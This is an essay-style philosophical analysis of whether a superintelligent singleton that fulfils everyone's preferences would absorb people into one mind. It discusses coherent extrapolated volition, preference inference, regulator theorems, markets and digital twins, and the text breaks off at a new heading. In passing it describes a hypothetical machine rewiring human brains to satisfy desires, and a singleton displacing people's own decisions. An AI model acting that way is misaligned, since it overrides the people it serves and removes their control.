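# Whether a Superintelligence That Fulfils Everyone's Preferences Would Absorb the Minds It Models

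## The argument and four things "absorb" could mean

A superintelligence is a machine that reasons and plans far better than any human being. Philosophers and AI researchers have long discussed what such a machine should do if it came to govern the world, and one common answer is that it should give people what they want. To do that well, it would have to know a great deal about every person. This can seem to imply that a machine which held everybody's values and beliefs, and acted on all of them, would have taken everybody into itself, leaving one mind to govern where there had been billions. Whether that follows is a question for ethics, the philosophy of mind and decision theory, and much of the relevant writing is about human beings rather than machines.

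### The terms

A machine that governed the world without rivals would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

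The definition leaves open how many minds exist below the highest level. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only maintain a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. Anyone who thinks a preference-fulfilling singleton would become a single mind therefore needs a further argument. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, calls the story of one all-powerful machine "AI Monotheism" and contrasts it with a world of many AIs.

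Preference fulfilment means acting so that people actually get what they want, rather than merely believe they have it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that a machine with the goal of satisfying as many human desires as possible might do best by rewiring people's brains until they wanted only to lie on the ground. Each person's preferences are partly inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies all of them, and different people's preferences conflict. Replacing these preferences with easy, compatible ones would remove both obstacles. Muehlhauser and Helm favour theories that count extrapolated preferences, which are those a person would have if they knew more and had thought longer. The absorption argument takes the same form whether the machine serves present preferences or extrapolated ones.

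Philosophers use "attitude" as a general word for a belief, desire, preference or value. A model of a person is stored information and the computation that uses it to predict what that person believes, wants or will do. A shopkeeper's memory of what a customer usually buys is a very small model. A complete readout of someone's brain state is at the other extreme, and the best-known proposal for a superintelligence of this kind includes it as one option.

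### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made that proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for but not what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The machine would work out such volitions for all of humankind by estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought more quickly, had a character closer to the one they would like, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where the results agree. A strong and settled wish among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one among 60%, and preventing something would generally take less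 agreement than bringing it about. (Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky had demoted these particular rules to possible later additions.) If the wishes do not agree, the machine may conclude that humanity does not want anything in this sense. The whole arrangement is a starting point, since the extrapolated wishes could lead to a different one. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents it as a plan for builders who are extremely confident that they can make an advanced machine pursue complicated goals.

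Yudkowsky also considers a simpler plan, giving each person their own wish, but rejects it as a starting point. He argues that a machine that starts from a collective decision can later hand decisions over to individuals, but one that starts from individual wishes would make permanent the programmers' first guess about who counts as an individual and how one person's wishes bear on another's. Both plans require knowledge of particular people, which is where the argument for absorption begins.

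### The argument

1. To fulfil everyone's preferences, a singleton must have a detailed model of each person.
2. A detailed model of a person contains that person's values and beliefs.
3. A system that contains values and beliefs, and acts on them, has them as its own.
4. A single system that has everyone's values and beliefs as its own is one mind, in which people are no longer distinct.

Therefore, a singleton that fulfils everyone's preferences absorbs everyone into one mind.

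Suppose Ana repairs boats in a yard on a river. She wants the yard to stay open but would give it up if her daughter needed her. She wrongly believes that the river will not flood again. To do right by Ana, the singleton has to know all this, and also how her wishes would change if she saw the flood records (premise 1). Whatever it stores has to represent the wish, the exception and the mistaken belief, or its predictions about her will fail (premise 2).

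Next, the stored wish affects what the singleton does. It builds a flood wall because Ana wants the yard to survive. In a human being, a desire is roughly a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and the stored wish now plays the same role in the machine. Premise 3 is therefore that the wish to keep the yard open is one of the singleton's own. But Ana's downstream neighbour wants no wall, because it would send the water onto his fields. The singleton cannot fully satisfy both, so it weighs one wish against the other, much as a single person weighs the wish to travel against the wish to save money, and makes one decision. Premise 4 extends this to billions of people. All their wishes and beliefs now feed one decision process, and there seems to be no boundary within it between Ana and her neighbour.

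### Four senses of absorption

Ana is still standing in her yard, so it is unclear what being absorbed would mean for her. "Absorb" could describe at least four different events.

The mildest is copying, in which the system holds information about her attitudes. For example, its memory might record that Ana wants the yard to stay open. This is a labelled attitude, meaning that it is stored as somebody else's. The system need not share it, just as a biographer of Napoleon need not want to invade Russia. Copying can happen without the other three. An archive could keep the record without acting on it or feeling anything, while Ana ran the yard as she pleased.

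In adoption, the attitude becomes the system's own, so the system itself wants the yard to stay open. If Ana grew tired of boats, a system that only served her labelled wish would lose its reason to protect the yard, whereas a system that had adopted the wish might go on protecting it. Adoption doesn't require a record of Ana. A programmer who had heard her talk might write "keep the yard open" into a machine's goals and leave her name out. The machine would then pursue her wish with no information that it was hers. It might have no experiences, and it might pursue the wish only by offering a grant that she was free to refuse.

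Inclusion, by contrast, means that the modelling creates a subject of experience, a being that can feel, inside the system. Suppose the system predicts how Ana would take the loss of the yard by running a simulation of her so detailed that something in it grieves. Yudkowsky lists a version of this worry among the questions people often ask him. The Ana outside the system might never learn of the simulation, and her life would go on as before. The system might have no interest of its own in boatyards. It might not have copied Ana's attitudes either, since a stand-in based on the average boat repairer could feel things and yet want none of what Ana wants.

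Displacement means that the Ana outside the system stops being an independent source of decisions. The system might book her repairs, answer her customers and settle her quarrels so early and so well that she had nothing left to decide. The rewiring that Muehlhauser and Helm describe would displace her faster. But displacement requires no knowledge of Ana. A despotic machine that assigned all work by lottery and enforced the result would displace her without modelling her, sharing any of her wishes or containing a simulation of her.

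In these terms, premises 1 and 2 lead to copying, and premise 3 leads to adoption. Premise 4 is harder to place because "no longer distinct" could mean that everyone's adopted attitudes have merged into one outlook, that the people themselves are in some way inside the machine, or that the people outside have stopped deciding for themselves.

### Where the parts come from

No single author seems to have stated the whole argument. Its parts come from several writers, most of whom had other purposes.

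The requirement for detailed models comes from the discussion of extrapolated volition. When a correspondent asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said he had in mind "a detailed model of each individual mind", with as much detail as the task required.

The step from knowing a desire to having it is much older. In *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce (1885) observed that we ordinarily know a neighbour's will from outside, as a force that helps or hinders us. He held that realising it fully means grasping what it is for the neighbour. Royce argued that anyone who does this must strive for the neighbour as much as for himself: "Ours is one life." He thought the insight never lasts, because passion soon clouds it. A profile in The Philosophers' Magazine summarises his view as the claim that one cannot have the idea of a desire without participating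 in it to some degree. In the twentieth century, the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued on different grounds that fully knowing a preference means acquiring it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that an agent's motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes for the agent to "have" them. This gives "acts on them" in premise 3 a more exact sense. In a 2004 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky said that the collective volition would be the same function that makes decisions about the machine's own code, not something external that an independent machine tries to satisfy. On this description, there is no separate agent with its own wishes carrying out the wishes of humankind.

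Royce is also a source for the last step, from everyone's attitudes to one mind. He wrote that all the struggling life of the world becomes one to a person with full moral insight, because that person identifies with every struggling aim. But he insisted that the conflict among the aims stays real and that harmony must still be worked for. In his metaphysics, he went further and held that every individual consciousness is a component of one cosmic mind, though he denied that individuals are "things in the dream" of anyone else (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Josiah Royce*). Much later, John Rawls and Bernard Williams criticised the idea of combining everyone's preferences in one decision-maker. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom applies a version of the idea to software. Programs that can duplicate themselves and swap memories might form a "functional soup", in which it would make more sense,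 for some purposes, to tell agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or personalities.

Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) comes closest in the AI literature to making the whole argument. His example is a machine designed to produce paperclips. Even this goal is too complicated to specify in advance (do staples count?), so the machine has to learn it by looking for the version that fits best with its other beliefs and goals. This coherence extends over time, so the machine must also consider the goals of its future selves. Because software can split and duplicate, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Looking back, the machine also finds no sharp line between its own goals and its designers', or between its designers' goals and those of other people. It ends up reasoning over the goals of all creatures to form its own.

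Petersen regards this as good news. He writes that such reasoning "plausibly just is ethical reasoning" and notes its similarity to coherent extrapolated volition. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His machine takes everyone's goals into account when it forms its own, which blurs the lines between persons. This is close to premises 3 and 4, but his conclusion is about how the machine would treat people, and he does not claim that they would become parts of it.

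## How much of a person must be modelled to give them what they want

According to premise 1, a singleton needs a detailed model of each person before it can fulfil everyone's preferences. Watching what people do may not be enough to build one, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose that Ana, the boat repairer, buys oak planks every spring although the merchant also sells larch. She may prefer oak and know how to get it. She may prefer larch but consistently mistake one wood for the other. Or she may have no preference and take the stack nearest the door out of habit. All three explanations fit every purchase she has made, but each calls for a different kind of help.

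### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general and that more observation does not remove it. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and error. Together, R and p produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer can see the policy and has to infer R from it.

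For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π, because a planner can output π whatever R is. Ana's purchases are therefore compatible with her wanting oak, wanting larch or wanting her own yard to fail.

Choosing the simplest account that fits Ana's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any planner and reward function that fit Ana's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a few lines of code to that program turns it into any of three absurd accounts of her, so these accounts are among the simplest that fit.

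| Account of Ana | Planner | Reward function | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants exactly what she does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
| She wants the opposite of what she does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Stop her |
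| She wants nothing | Produces her behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing would help |

A sensible account of Ana, on which she mostly wants what she goes after and makes certain mistakes, is probably longer because it has to include the size of each mistake. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Ana would include such figures for every kind of choice she makes. Their claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture, which they support with argument but do not prove. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its mirror image, which reverses both all of Ana's wants and the way her planner uses them. The mirror image produces the same behaviour and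 needs only a few more lines of code.

The result holds even though the machine is given Ana's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and an exact description of how her surroundings work. The main technical assumption is that the programming language is reasonable, meaning that operations such as "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short, since a contrived language could make any account look simple. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not single out the sensible account. Whatever the machine does for Ana, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the evidence.

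People nevertheless judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that nobody could learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone, but they are fairly hopeful that a machine given a small set of them could infer the rest from data.

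So a record of behaviour is not enough, as premise 1 states. The machine also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. More detail about Ana would not provide one, since a machine that already predicts her perfectly has nothing left to learn from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such standards differ between cultures and between people within a culture. The singleton's record that "Ana wants X" is therefore partly an interpretation, and some of it comes from whoever supplied the standard.

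Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to consider whether looking inside a person's head would help reveal what she wants. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's chances by the odds, or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his chances by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimates Bob's chances from the cards or from his confidence.

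This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program stand for, and a brain has no variable names. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the difficulty with an old philosophical example, a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog's brain may have registered a fly, or food, or only a dark moving spot, and its wiring alone does not determine which. Petersen suspects, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that for a simple frog there is no fact of the matter. Each additional sense, and any capacity to learn from failure, would rule out some interpretations. Ana deals with planks in far more ways than the frog deals with flies, so a scan of her brain would narrow the options a great deal, but someone or something would still have to interpret the scan.

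### Beliefs, and what people would want if they knew more

Even if everyone were perfectly rational, their beliefs would make it harder to infer what they want from what they do. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the petrol in front of him is gin. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief together explain what he does, but he did not want petrol. An observer who assumed the man knew what he was drinking would conclude that he liked petrol.

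A machine needs to know very little about this man to serve him. He wants gin and is wrong about the bottle, but his politics and childhood are irrelevant. If he has said he wants gin, the machine can pour him some without knowing what he believes about the bottle. His belief matters when the machine is inferring his desire from his behaviour or deciding whether to warn him.

Extrapolated preferences require modelling far more of a person. Suppose the man would want no drink at all if he had seen the results of his liver test. To know this, the machine has to predict his response to news he has never received. He might accept it, dispute it or drink more out of fright. His response depends on his trust in doctors, his fear of illness and what he thinks his friends would say, so the machine has to model much of the rest of his mind as well as the one desire and one belief.

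The order in which he learned things could also matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Ten pieces of news can arrive in 3,628,800 orders. If the order changes what the man ends up wanting, the machine has to try many orders or have a reason to prefer one.

People often have to work out what they want even when they have no new information. Petersen tells the story of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who received an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two jobs on ten objectives and weighted the scores. They then behaved for a week as though they had decided, to see how they slept. Petersen makes up a smaller version with three objectives. Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. If the weights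 are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins 67 to 61. If they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins 69 to 61. A machine that had all six scores would still need the weights to work out which job Raiffa wanted, and Raiffa seems to have been unsure enough of his weights to want the week's trial. To work out his preference before he did, a machine would have to predict how that week would go.

What counts as extrapolation is also unclear. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who ends up wanting to spread good cheer. Perhaps Scrooge always wanted to be happy and learned a better way to achieve that. In that case, a machine that gave away his money before his conversion would have served a wish he already had. Or perhaps he acquired a new final goal, and the machine would have imposed someone else's values on the old Scrooge. Petersen finds no sharp line between the two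 descriptions. A more detailed model of Scrooge would predict his conversion more accurately without showing which description was right.

### What the theorems about control prove

Two mathematical results can seem to offer a quick argument for premise 1, because they appear to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If so, a singleton that managed human affairs would have to contain models of human beings, whatever method it used.

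The older result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system that produces events, such as the changing level of Ana's river, and a regulator that produces responses, such as opening and closing a sluice gate. The event and response together determine an outcome, here the depth of water in the yard. Conant and Ashby define regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means that they vary as little as possible. They prove that the simplest of the regulators that do best by this measure gives one fixed response to each event, which makes its behaviour a mapping from events to responses.

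The proof is short. Suppose that at a certain river level the gate sometimes opens and sometimes stays shut, producing two different depths in the yard. A designer could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting some probability from the rarer depth to the more common one, so the regulator was not among the best. In any of the best regulators, all the responses to a given river level must therefore lead to the same depth, and the designer can keep any one of them and drop the others.

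In this theorem, "model" means only that the regulator's responses are a function of the events. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though these are needlessly complicated. Later critics have found the word misleading. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the function can be constant, with the same response to every event. A gate welded half open could then count as a model of the river. johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that the best noise-free regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses its response, though it need not do so. The same post gives a modified theorem, with conditions under which a regulator does have to build a model internally. A bad outcome can also have low entropy, as when the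 water in a yard is two metres deep every day.

A grocer who reorders bread whenever the shelf is empty follows a rule of the kind Conant and Ashby describe. The rule contains no information about why anyone likes bread.

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved something stronger. Their agent receives goals and acts to achieve them in an environment with a finite number of states. The goals can be chains of subgoals, and the number of links, n, is the goal's depth. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They show that anyone who can query such an agent can recover these probabilities from its choices alone, with an error of at most

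√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the behaviour of an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 reveals P to within about 0.075. At depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.0075. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore encode more accurate knowledge of the world in its behaviour.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely Ana is to accept a grant when the agent offers her one. The observer sets the agent a goal it can reach in either of two ways: make 100 offers and get at most 40 acceptances, or make 100 offers and get more than 40. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first move, and its choice shows which result it treats as more likely. The observer then repeats the test with 41, 42 and so on. The number at which the agent switches is close to the typical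 number of acceptances, and dividing it by 100 gives an estimate of the probability.

In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be perfect at its task while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with this information or knows anything in a deeper sense.

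People do not fit the assumptions very well. The environment's probabilities must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. But Ana would tire of the offers long before the hundredth, and death is irreversible. The original proof also required the agent to see the whole state of the world, whereas Ana's wishes are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed that last requirement and extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. It also showed that, for agents that do not randomise, much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough to recover the probabilities.

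The extension depends on how the goals are worded. If they refer to the hidden state of the world, an agent that achieves them reliably must have the probabilities for that state. If they refer only to what the agent can observe, Cifuentes notes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A singleton told to "bring it about that Ana has what she wants" has a goal of the first kind, while one told to "bring it about that Ana presses the button marked *satisfied*" has a goal of the second. Preference fulfilment is of the first kind, so the extended theorem seems to favour premise 1. But Cifuentes cautions that the result might fail for agents that must also be quick, because the agent in the proof has unlimited time and can do as well as possible by moving mostly at random.

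Neither theorem is specifically about minds. At most, Richens and colleagues' result requires a capable singleton to predict Ana's actions well wherever its goals depend on them, and only in as much detail as those goals involve. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine starts with perfect knowledge of what she will do and still cannot infer what she wants. A general agent may well need a model of how people behave, but the theorems do not imply that this model would capture their values.

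### Serving people without knowing them

Shops, elections and waiters satisfy people's preferences using very little information about them. This is the main evidence against premise 1, and economists have explained in detail how it works.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) begins by observing that the problem of a rational economic order would be simple for anyone who had all the relevant information, including everyone's preferences, but no one has it. Much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as which of Ana's customers can wait until May, and there is too much of it to send to a central planner. Hayek argued that prices coordinate people's decisions instead. His best-known example is the market for tin. If something disrupts the supply, the price goes up, and, as Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society*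 summarises the case, the people who use tin need to know only that it has become more expensive. They then use less of it or find a substitute, and no central planner has to know what they were using it for.

Later economists made the claim precise. If an auctioneer announces a price for every good and proposes a share for each person, each person can check privately whether their share is the best they could buy at those prices, then accept or refuse. If everyone accepts, the allocation is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The auctioneer learns this without seeing anyone's preferences. In the textbook economy, where people can divide goods as finely as they like and prefer balanced bundles, no other method from a wide class can verify an efficient allocation with less communication.

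Much more may have to be communicated when goods come in whole units and depend on one another. A slipway may be worth nothing to Ana without a winch, and the winch little without the slipway. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that finds the most valuable allocation must also discover prices that support it, and that these may have to include a separate price for every possible bundle. There are 2^L − 1 bundles of L items, so thirty items make 1,073,741,823. In the worst case, the procedure has to communicate at least as much as one person's complete preferences, even if everyone reports truthfully. Just guaranteeing a better result than selling all the items as a single lot requires an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

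How much communication this takes depends on people's preferences. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never makes a buyer want less of another, one price per item is enough, and those prices can be found with a manageable amount of communication. If the only restriction is that each extra item is worth less the more a person already has, exact efficiency can again require exponential communication. If all the items are identical, an exact solution needs as many numbers as there are items, but an approximate one needs only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of L. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends the approach beyond the division of goods to a large class of rules for collective choice. For these rules, too, checking a decision reveals the least about people's preferences when each person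 is given a set of options and confirms that the proposed one is their favourite in the set.

These results support Hayek in the easy cases, but in the hard ones they give a singleton a motive to build models of people. Nisan and Segal wrote that a billion numbers were beyond any human or machine. A computer can now store that many easily, but Ana would need 34 years to state them at one per second without sleeping. A machine that could predict her answers would not have to ask. Nisan and Segal say that the only hope of avoiding enormous communication is to know in advance that people's preferences belong to some convenient class, and a good model of Ana is advance knowledge of this kind.

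Prices have other limits. They count a wish in proportion to the money behind it. They also work badly for things that people share, such as the flood wall that Ana wants and her downstream neighbour does not. Each person would need a personal price for the same wall, and to set those prices someone would have to learn what the wall is worth to each of them. Votes need even less information than prices, only one answer per voter in a yes-or-no referendum, but they ignore how strongly anyone feels. Direct requests can express almost anything, but they can rest on a false belief, as the thirsty man's request for the bottle does. Prices have the same weakness, because he could also buy petrol believing it was gin.

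Even so, correcting a false belief does not always require a model of the person who holds it. A "petrol" label on a bottle protects every customer, and whoever prints it needs to know only that people do not want to drink petrol. Similarly, a singleton could publish the flood records and let Ana draw her own conclusions, in which case the only complete copy of her values would be the one in her own mind.

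Premise 1 therefore holds for some designs and fails for others. A singleton that kept markets and elections running, answered requests and told people the truth would need to know a fair amount about human beings in general but very little about each person. It would not fulfil preferences perfectly, especially where goods depend on one another or where people disagree about something they share. A singleton that tried to allocate such goods optimally would need far more information about each person, either from the people themselves or from models of them. A singleton that acted before anyone asked would also need far more, because it would have to predict each request. Coherent extrapolated volition requires the most information. The learning and reflection it assumes never take place, so nobody can report the result and the machine has to compute it.

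Even in these designs, how much detail the machine needs depends on which decisions it makes. A machine that decides only about flood walls doesn't need to model Ana's taste in music, and even a singleton may leave most decisions to others. The machine needs a detailed model of everyone when it controls most of what matters to people and either extrapolates their preferences or acts without asking them.

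### How well present systems predict individuals

A superintelligence could presumably model people much better than any existing machine, but present systems give some idea of how much information it takes to predict a person, and of how easy it is to overestimate how accurate the predictions are. Most of the evidence concerns digital twins, which in this literature are large language models that receive information about a real person and answer questions as that person would.

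*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, drew the most attention to the idea. They built twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews, then gave the twins questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they took the survey again. For instance, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, a twin with this relative accuracy matches 68% of them.

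Later results were less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a large set of comparisons between people and their twins, in which the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. By the usual rule of squaring the correlation, the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. They were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information, which treats everybody alike. The data behind the 85% figure are not public, according to the paper, which makes it hard to study why those twins did so well.

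The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Suppose 80% of the people on Ana's river want a flood wall. A model that answers "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it can't identify the people who don't want one. A model can be accurate by capturing what people have in common, while correlation measures how well it captures the differences between them. A planner choosing a single policy for everybody might need to know only what people have in common. A machine that gives each person what they want needs to know how they differ, and the twins of 2025 were weak at predicting this.

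Studies from 2026 use more specific tasks and stricter tests. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used twins to predict how effective a particular person would find a particular message. This is much closer to what a preference-fulfilling machine would need to know than a general attitude survey is, and it involves only a small part of a person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares twins with human participants on a standard personality questionnaire and on experiments about common errors of judgement. Among other things, it tests whether the questionnaire's items relate to the underlying traits in the same way for twins as for people. A twin could get Ana's overall anxiety score right while getting most of the individual answers wrong, and it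 would then be a poor guide to what worries her.

A superintelligence could do better than the weak results of 2025, since language models have improved quickly and it would have far more to go on than an interview. But the way Park and colleagues calculate relative accuracy points to a limit that better machines would not remove. People do not always give the same answer twice. If Ana would say one thing on Monday and another on Thursday, a perfect model could predict both answers, but the machine would still have to decide which to act on. Survey answers are also behaviour, so, as with the oak planks, a twin that reproduced all of Ana's answers would not settle which of the things she says and does reflect what she wants and which are mistakes.

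## Whether representing someone's beliefs and desires means having them

Suppose the singleton has an accurate model of Ana. According to premise 3, a system that contains her beliefs and desires, and acts on them, has them as its own. Ordinary life seems full of counterexamples. A doctor may know that a patient believes in a quack cure, and choose her words accordingly, without believing in the cure herself. But she may also come to want what the patient wants, such as a summer without pain, and it is less obvious that this want is only information about the patient.

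### What makes an attitude one's own

Petersen relies on functionalism, the view that a system has a mental state if its inputs, internal processing and outputs fit together in the right way. Roughly, a belief is information that the system relies on when it draws conclusions and chooses actions, and a desire directs those actions towards some result. Nobody takes seriously the claim that an ordinary paperclip machine "wants" to bend wire whenever it "believes" that wire is coming in, because the machine stops making paperclips as soon as the wire goes in crooked. Petersen then imagines a machine that fetches more wire when it runs low, guards its power supply, experiments with new designs and talks people into bringing it metal. He thinks a functionalist should say that this machine really does want to make paperclips.

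*Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the corresponding point about belief. A system can carry information without believing it, and even a mind that has beliefs has representations that are not beliefs. Beliefs differ from other representations in their standard of correctness. If I believe that a bridge is safe and it isn't, I have made a mistake, but I can imagine a safe bridge without being mistaken about anything. The record "Ana believes that the bridge is safe" is correct if Ana believes it, even if the bridge has collapsed.

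### Pretence and simulation

Developmental psychology has a theory of how a mind can use a false representation without coming to believe it. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending does not wreck a small child's knowledge of the world. Most children start to pretend between 18 and 24 months of age, when they are still finding out what things are. If a child who pretended that a banana was a telephone simply stored "this banana is a telephone", her idea of a telephone would stretch to include bananas, and she would know less the more she pretended.

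Leslie answers that the child copies an ordinary representation and puts the copy in the mental equivalent of quotation marks, which he calls decoupling. The original still guides how she treats bananas, while the copy loses its normal connection to truth and can be changed freely. The full representation has three parts: a person, an attitude and the quoted content, as in "Mother pretends 'this banana is a telephone'". Leslie thinks that the same form lets people understand one another's beliefs. "John believes the cat is white", for example, can be true whatever colour the cat is. Leslie also points out that when I believe that someone believes something, the second "believes" is part of the content of my own belief.

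Quoted content can still affect what someone infers and does. A child pretends that an empty cup contains tea, turns it over and concludes that the table is wet. She uses her ordinary knowledge of liquids to reach this conclusion, but Leslie proposes that conclusions drawn from quoted content stay quoted, so she does not think that the table is really wet. Yet she really does turn over the cup, so a representation she does not believe has helped to produce a real action. This is awkward for premise 3, which treats acting on an attitude as a sign of having it.

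In simulation theory, the predictor comes closer to being in the other person's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains how a chess player can predict an opponent's move without any theory of how people think. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, feeds them into the mechanism she uses for her own decisions, and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. Alvin Goldman, a leading proponent of the theory, treats such simulated states as imperfect copies of real ones, which the mechanism produces while disconnected from action.

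Goldman's simulator has to keep its own attitudes out of the simulation and keep the simulated attitudes from guiding its own actions. If the player forgets to set aside her knowledge that her knight is bait, she will wrongly predict that her opponent won't take it. If her opponent's goal stays active in her after the prediction, she will start choosing moves that help her opponent.

A superintelligence could predict people without running their wishes through its own planner. The encyclopedia's entry describes an imaginary character, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, who forms an image of a banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision instead of reusing the part of her mind that sees. She is not simulating anything if simulation is defined as requiring such reuse. A machine could work out Ana's next move in the same way, without needing anything in its own decision-making to resemble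 her wish. If it did run her wishes through its own planner, it would have to stop them from guiding its own actions.

### Ana at the bridge

Ana wants to get to the far bank of the river, and she believes the footbridge is safe. The system has inspection data showing one support has rotted through. It predicts she will step onto the bridge in about five minutes, so it closes the bridge, tells her why and sends a boat.

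| Ana's attitude | What it helps the system predict | What the system does for its sake |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that the bridge is safe | She will walk onto it | Nothing |
| Wants to cross by the bridge | She will take this path and not the road | Nothing, since she wants this only because of her mistake |
| Wants to be on the far bank | She will look for another way over | Sends a boat |
| Wants to stay alive | She will turn back if she hears about the support | Closes the bridge and warns her |

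If the system shared Ana's belief that the bridge is safe, it would have no reason to close it and might send a repair cart across. The system uses her belief only as a fact about her, to predict where she will be in five minutes. An enemy who wanted her dead could make the same prediction from the same records and would leave the bridge open. The system differs from the enemy because it also treats her wish to be on the far bank as a reason to get her there.

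This difference between beliefs and desires holds beyond the bridge example. A belief is supposed to fit the facts, and the system has its own evidence about the facts. If Ana had been an engineer who had tested the support that morning, the system might have come to agree with her. But it would have been relying on her as a good witness, and it would have dropped the belief on learning that her instruments were faulty, even if she still held it. By contrast, no inspection could show that the far bank is the wrong place to want to be. A system that exists to fulfil preferences has little to weigh against her wish except other wishes, hers or somebody else's. Premise 3 is therefore unconvincing for beliefs but plausible for desires.

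### Whatever Ana wants

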